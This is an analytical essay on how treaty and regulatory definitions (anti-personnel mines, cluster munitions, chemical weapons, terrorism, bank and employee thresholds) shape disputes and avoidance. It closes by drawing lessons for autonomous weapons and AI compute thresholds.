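Some anti-tank mines have a tilt rod, a thin pole that sticks up from the ground and sets off the mine when a vehicle pushes it over. A person walking through long grass can also push it over. Whether such a mine is an illegal anti-personnel mine depends on how the word "designed" is interpreted.

The CCW's rules on mines, revised in 1996, define anti-personnel mines as those "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person, which leaves out mines designed mainly for another purpose. A year later in Oslo, the negotiators of the Mine Ban Convention deliberately dropped "primarily". Their treaty bans any mine "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", but exempts anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if someone tampers with it. According to Human Rights Watch's *Antivehicle Mines with Sensitive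 Fuzes or Antihandling Devices* (2002), campaigners at Oslo called the exemption the treaty's major weakness because they thought many of these mines could work like anti-personnel mines.

Removing the word "primarily" ended the argument about which of a mine's purposes was primary, but governments then disagreed about what "designed to" means. The ICRC's *"Anti-vehicle" mines with sensitive fuses* (2006) collects their statements. Britain held that "designed to" doesn't mean "capable of", since a test of capability might cover every munition that a person could detonate in some rare circumstance. France added that defining a weapon by its effects was contrary to the law of armed conflict. The ICRC replied that "design" means neither intent nor the label on the mine, and that if a person can easily set off a mine, this is because of how it was built. It argued that any other reading would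 mean the treaty forbids killing a person with a small mine but allows it with a much larger one.

One sentence could have removed this ambiguity, but the parties never agreed on one, presumably because either version would have had drawbacks. The ICRC's reading would have required some armies to give up anti-tank mines they wanted to keep. New Zealand pointed out that Britain's reading would have let a state lay very sensitive mines and say they were meant for vehicles. Britain's worry about rare circumstances was also reasonable. The ICRC's word "easily" addresses it but is vague. Canada and Zambia made the standard more precise by requiring that a pressure fuse not respond to less than 150 kilograms. Even that doesn't separate people from vehicles perfectly, since a running adult's foot can briefly press down with more than twice the runner's weight.

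Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* lists fuses with acoustic, infra-red and seismic sensors for which there wasn't enough data to tell whether a passer-by could trigger them. Manufacturers could settle this by testing the fuses, without any change to the treaty.

By 2006 the ICRC could list 22 states that considered mines with sensitive fuses banned or leaned towards that view, and six that disagreed or wanted to discuss them elsewhere. Governments agreed more closely on which fuses to give up than on whether the treaty banned them. Hungary withdrew 400,000 anti-vehicle mines with tilt rods from service and had destroyed 40,000 by the end of 2003. Slovakia began destroying nearly 9,000. Sweden, one of the six, forbade its soldiers to take certain mines out of storage without first removing the tripwires. Britain, the most articulate opponent of the ICRC's reading,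 still said it found tilt rods, tripwires and break wires unacceptable on anti-tank mines.

The definition has worked fairly well for homemade mines, which armed groups now use widely. People often call these "improvised explosive devices", a term that has no agreed international meaning and also includes remotely controlled bombs. The ICRC has complained that the term causes confusion about which of these devices the convention covers. But the convention's wording doesn't mention factories or armies, so the definition covers a homemade device that explodes when someone steps on it. ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the campaigners' annual survey, counts such devices as anti-personnel mines.

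The Ottawa Convention's definition of a mine did not stop governments from leaving once they wanted mines again. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have all left, Poland last, on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). UN News (2025) reports that they cited the threat from Russia after its invasion of Ukraine. Estonia had told campaigners in 2006 that nobody should use mines with tripwires, break wires or tilt rods, which is close to the broadest reading of the ban. Its doubts in 2025 were about whether to be bound at all. Ukraine is still a party but says it has suspended the treaty for the duration of the war. Global Rift reports that, according to the UN and legal experts, the treaty doesn't allow this.

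### Five conditions for a cluster munition

A cluster munition scatters small bombs, or submunitions, over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, adopted in 2008, bans munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A British statute reproduces this definition as *Definition of cluster munition and related terms* (2010).

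Several European armies had a newer kind of artillery shell that they wanted to keep. It releases two submunitions, each with sensors that search the ground below for a vehicle and fire at it. Negotiators could have exempted "sensor-fuzed weapons" by name, but then any manufacturer could have added a cheap sensor and claimed the exemption. They listed technical conditions instead. According to a teaching unit on *Cluster munitions*, the aim was to ban every type that caused a humanitarian problem while leaving out sensor-fuzed munitions with few submunitions and higher reliability. To escape the ban, a munition must meet all of these conditions:

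1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each has an electronic feature that deactivates it.

Each extra condition broadens the ban because the conditions belong to an exemption. In Geneva, "identify, select and engage" is part of the main definition, so adding functions narrows what it covers. Drafters who want a long list of conditions to restrain weapons should therefore put it in an exemption.

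The European shells meet the conditions. The American CBU-105 bomb carries ten canisters, each of which releases four target-seeking warheads, so it fails the first condition whether someone counts the canisters or the warheads. The numbers are somewhat arbitrary. A munition with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms is legal if it has the other features, while one with ten heavier and more reliable submunitions isn't. But the number and weight of submunitions are easy to check, and an engineer can look for the two required electronic features. The third condition takes more judgment, since a sensor may be "designed to" detect a tank and still be bad at it. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) is a special report on whether such munitions comply, so even five fairly exact conditions can require specialist analysis.

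National laws can also change a precise text slightly. The treaty's exemption opens with its purpose of avoiding indiscriminate effects and the risks from unexploded submunitions. Department of Justice Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) omits that purpose and exempts a munition "designed to contain" fewer than ten submunitions, where the treaty uses "contains". If a munition did badly in a reliability test, a lawyer could argue from the treaty that it no longer served the exemption's purpose. That argument would be harder to make from the Canadian text alone.

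Among states that joined, the conditions seem to have largely settled which munitions the ban covers. The remaining dispute is over membership. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined, and all three have used or supplied cluster munitions in recent years. In March 2025 Lithuania became the first country to leave.

In the third condition, the 2008 drafters treated a submunition's ability to find its own target as a safeguard, because a weapon that hits one tank is better than one that covers a field in bomblets. In the Geneva negotiations for another treaty, the same ability brings a weapon under discussion, though the shell may still fall outside the GGE's description if the gunners have chosen a specific group of vehicles.

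### Chemicals and what people want them for

Factories use chlorine to purify water and make plastics, but armies used it as a poison in the First World War. A treaty that only listed banned substances would have to either prohibit chlorine's ordinary uses or leave chlorine weapons uncovered. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 therefore defines chemical weapons by purpose. *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, published by the OPCW, the organisation that carries out the convention, explains that a toxic chemical can count as a weapon depending on its intended use. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

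Because anyone can claim a permitted purpose, the definition also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with that purpose, which inspectors can check. NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention, describes this objective element as a protection against abuse of the intent test. A laboratory could justify keeping a gram of sarin to calibrate its detectors, but not 500 kilograms. The convention's lists of chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and let inspectors see. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) notes that a chemical meant for weapons counts as a chemical weapon whether or not it is listed.

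That feature mattered in 2018, when attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent, a type that was on no schedule. The substance counted as a chemical weapon without any amendment to the treaty, which would not have been true if the definition had relied on the schedules. The parties added Novichoks to the schedules the following year, which improved inspections but did not change the scope of the ban.

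Disputes over the Chemical Weapons Convention have mostly been about what counts as a permitted purpose. Police may use tear gas on rioters, but soldiers may not use it as a method of warfare, so whether the gas is lawful depends on how it is used. Law enforcement is a permitted purpose, and in 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, killing more than 100 hostages. Governments argued for years about whether the exemption covered such gases. In 2021 the parties decided, by 85 votes to 10, that spraying chemicals of this kind isn't consistent with law enforcement. Russia voted against the decision, and under the CCW's rules its objection would have been enough to block it.

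Other disputes were about the facts rather than the law. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018. Syria and Russia denied that this had happened, but didn't argue that dropping chlorine on people would have been allowed.

White phosphorus shows how the tests differ. Human Rights Watch explains that it falls outside the chemical weapons ban because armies use it to burn, not to poison. But if a force chose it for its toxicity, the ban would cover the same shells under the general purpose criterion. Protocol III can't make that adjustment because its definition depends only on the designer's intent.

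### Thirty years without a definition of terrorism

India proposed a comprehensive UN convention on terrorism in 1996, and states still haven't adopted one. They have disagreed more over the draft's exclusions than over its definition of the offence, even though "terrorism" is a vague and pejorative word. Broadly, a person commits the offence by unlawfully and intentionally causing death, serious injury or major damage in order to intimidate a population or coerce a government.

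The draft excludes the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict, because international humanitarian law already governs them. The Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states, wanted to say "parties" to a conflict and to mention foreign occupation. That wording would more clearly exclude a movement fighting an occupying army, whose struggle many of the group's members regard as legitimate. A second exclusion covers the official duties of a state's military if other international law *governs* them. The organisation wanted to require that they be *in conformity with* that law. If a pilot unlawfully bombs a market to terrify a city, the first version leaves the case to the law of war crimes, while the second could make the pilot a terrorist.

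Neither side gives way on "parties" or "in conformity with" because delegates know the legal consequences of the wording. The dispute resembles the one over "elaborate" and "negotiate" at the CCW in November 2026 more than the one over "functionally integrated". It involves interests, since several governments have a particular conflict in mind, but also a real disagreement about whether the same act is worse when a rebel commits it.

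Governments have not agreed on a definition of terrorism, so they have banned particular acts instead. Separate treaties deal with hijacking, hostage-taking and bombings, and a state can join all of them without deciding who is a freedom fighter. A 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which nearly every country has joined, describes in fairly general terms the acts that nobody may fund. But in 2001 the UN Security Council required every state to punish terrorism without defining it, and some governments then wrote definitions broad enough to cover peaceful opponents.

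### A bank below the line and firms with 49 employees

A numerical threshold should avoid most of these problems, but regulated firms may still object to it or try to stay below it. After the financial crisis of 2008, the US Congress ordered stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. Banks publish their assets every quarter, so everyone knew which ones the rule covered. Banks objected to the number because one with $60 billion in assets and a simple business had to meet many of the same kinds of requirement as one thirty times its size. Some banks stayed below the threshold instead. New York Community Bank kept its average assets just under $50 billion for several years, then let them grow past that level in 2018, the year Congress changed the law.

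That law raised the automatic threshold to $250 billion. For banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, Congress replaced the automatic rule with discretion, letting the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards if it judged them necessary. In 2019 the Fed put most banks of that size in its lightest category of enhanced supervision.

Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had urged Congress to raise the threshold, grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to more than $200 billion two years later. It failed in March 2023 after depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. The danger came mainly from its deposits and investments, and had little to do with its size. About 94% of its deposits were above the insured limit, which gave depositors strong reason to run, and it had put much of the money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates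 rose. Two days after the failure, the government guaranteed all the deposits, citing a risk to the financial system, although the bank was below the threshold meant to identify banks that could pose such a risk.

The old, lower threshold might not have prevented the failure. The Fed's own review found that under the earlier rules the bank would have had to hold more cash and easily sold assets. It would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short the following February, which might have forced it to act. The lower threshold would also have brought more scrutiny, but supervisors had already found many of the bank's weaknesses and were slow to press it to fix them. The Fed's annual stress test, which the bank hadn't yet had to take, assumed in 2022 that interest rates would stay very low, so passing it would have proved little.

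The best measurements of avoidance come from France, where a firm that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council, share profits with staff and follow a more elaborate procedure for collective redundancies. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined French firms from 1995 to 2007. They found a bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp fall at 50, which suggests that some firms were avoiding the threshold.

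They used the shape of that bulge to estimate what the duties cost. If the duties were cheap, few firms would give up growth to avoid them, and the bulge would be small. They estimated that the duties cost firms above the line the equivalent of a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the loss to the whole economy at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust as slowly as they do in France, and 1.3% if wages can fall freely. Unlike the bulge itself, the two GDP figures depend heavily on the economic model, in which productive firms stay too small and some workers lose their jobs.

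Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010) found that the bulge in the number of firms just below 50 employees is much less marked in payroll records than in tax returns. Some firms may therefore have avoided hiring a fiftieth worker, while others may have hired one and reported 49. A developer near a compute threshold can similarly train a smaller model or count fewer of the operations.

In 2019 France changed the rule so that many duties begin only after a firm has been above the threshold for five years in a row. Hiring a fiftieth worker no longer triggers those duties immediately. The threshold stayed at 50, and people continued to argue about whether small businesses should have these duties at all.

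### How the cases compare

| Case | Kind of test | Clear in use? | Avoidance | What became of the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incendiary weapons | Design purpose | Mostly | Armies can burn things with smoke shells | Continues, over coverage |
| Anti-personnel mines | Design, without "primarily" | Not for sensitive fuses | Makers could relabel mines | Eased in practice, then moved to membership |
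| Cluster munitions | Five technical conditions | Yes, for most munitions | Makers can build to the conditions | Largely ended among members |
| Chemical weapons | Intended purpose and quantity | Yes, if the facts are known | Secrecy and denial | Moved to permitted purposes and facts |
| Terrorism | None agreed | No common text to apply | Governments write their own definitions | Continues |
| US banks | Assets | Yes | Banks stayed just below | Moved to the number |
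| French firms | Employees | Yes, apart from reporting | Firms stayed at 49 or reported it | Moved to the burden |

The two numerical tests were the easiest to apply and also produced the clearest avoidance, because a firm can stop just short of a limit only if it knows where the limit is. It is harder to stay barely legal under the chemical weapons test, but somebody has to prove what the owner intended.

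The cluster munitions definition is the closest example of a precise definition ending a dispute, but its success may owe as much to which states took part as to its five conditions. Governments negotiated both the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Mine Ban Convention outside the CCW, and the states most committed to keeping the weapons mostly stayed away or didn't sign. Human Rights Watch wants governments to take white phosphorus to another forum for a similar reason, and Løvold thinks states that are serious about autonomous weapons will now have to do the same. A text that only has to satisfy willing states is easier to write, but it won't bind Russia or the United States.

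Seven cases can't support much generalisation, particularly since most are well known because people fought over them. Thousands of statutory definitions cause no trouble and get little attention. It is also impossible to test how the 1997 convention would have fared with a different definition of a mine. Poland would probably have left the convention in 2026 under any wording, so its departure is poor evidence about drafting.

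Autonomous weapons and AI models also differ from the items that earlier treaties defined. An inspector can press on a mine's fuse with a known weight, and the mine will respond the same way next year. An autonomous weapon can behave differently after a software update, so a technical condition that it meets in a test may not hold in the field. Intention is a weak test for these weapons because everyone who buys one intends to attack something with it. It is also a weak test for AI models, because a developer can intend only peaceful uses and still release a model that helps a stranger make a pathogen. A test of primary design would cover almost no general-purpose models, because they have no primary purpose.

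Compute thresholds are most like the bank and employee thresholds, but they go out of date faster. A workforce of fifty is about as significant as it was in 1995, while the same number of training operations produces a more capable model every year. Avoidance would also be harder to detect. France has enough firms for a bulge at 49 employees to stand out in a graph. If three of the dozen or so largest models had been trained with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations, that could easily be chance, and a regulator would need to see the developers' plans to find out whether they had stayed below the threshold deliberately.
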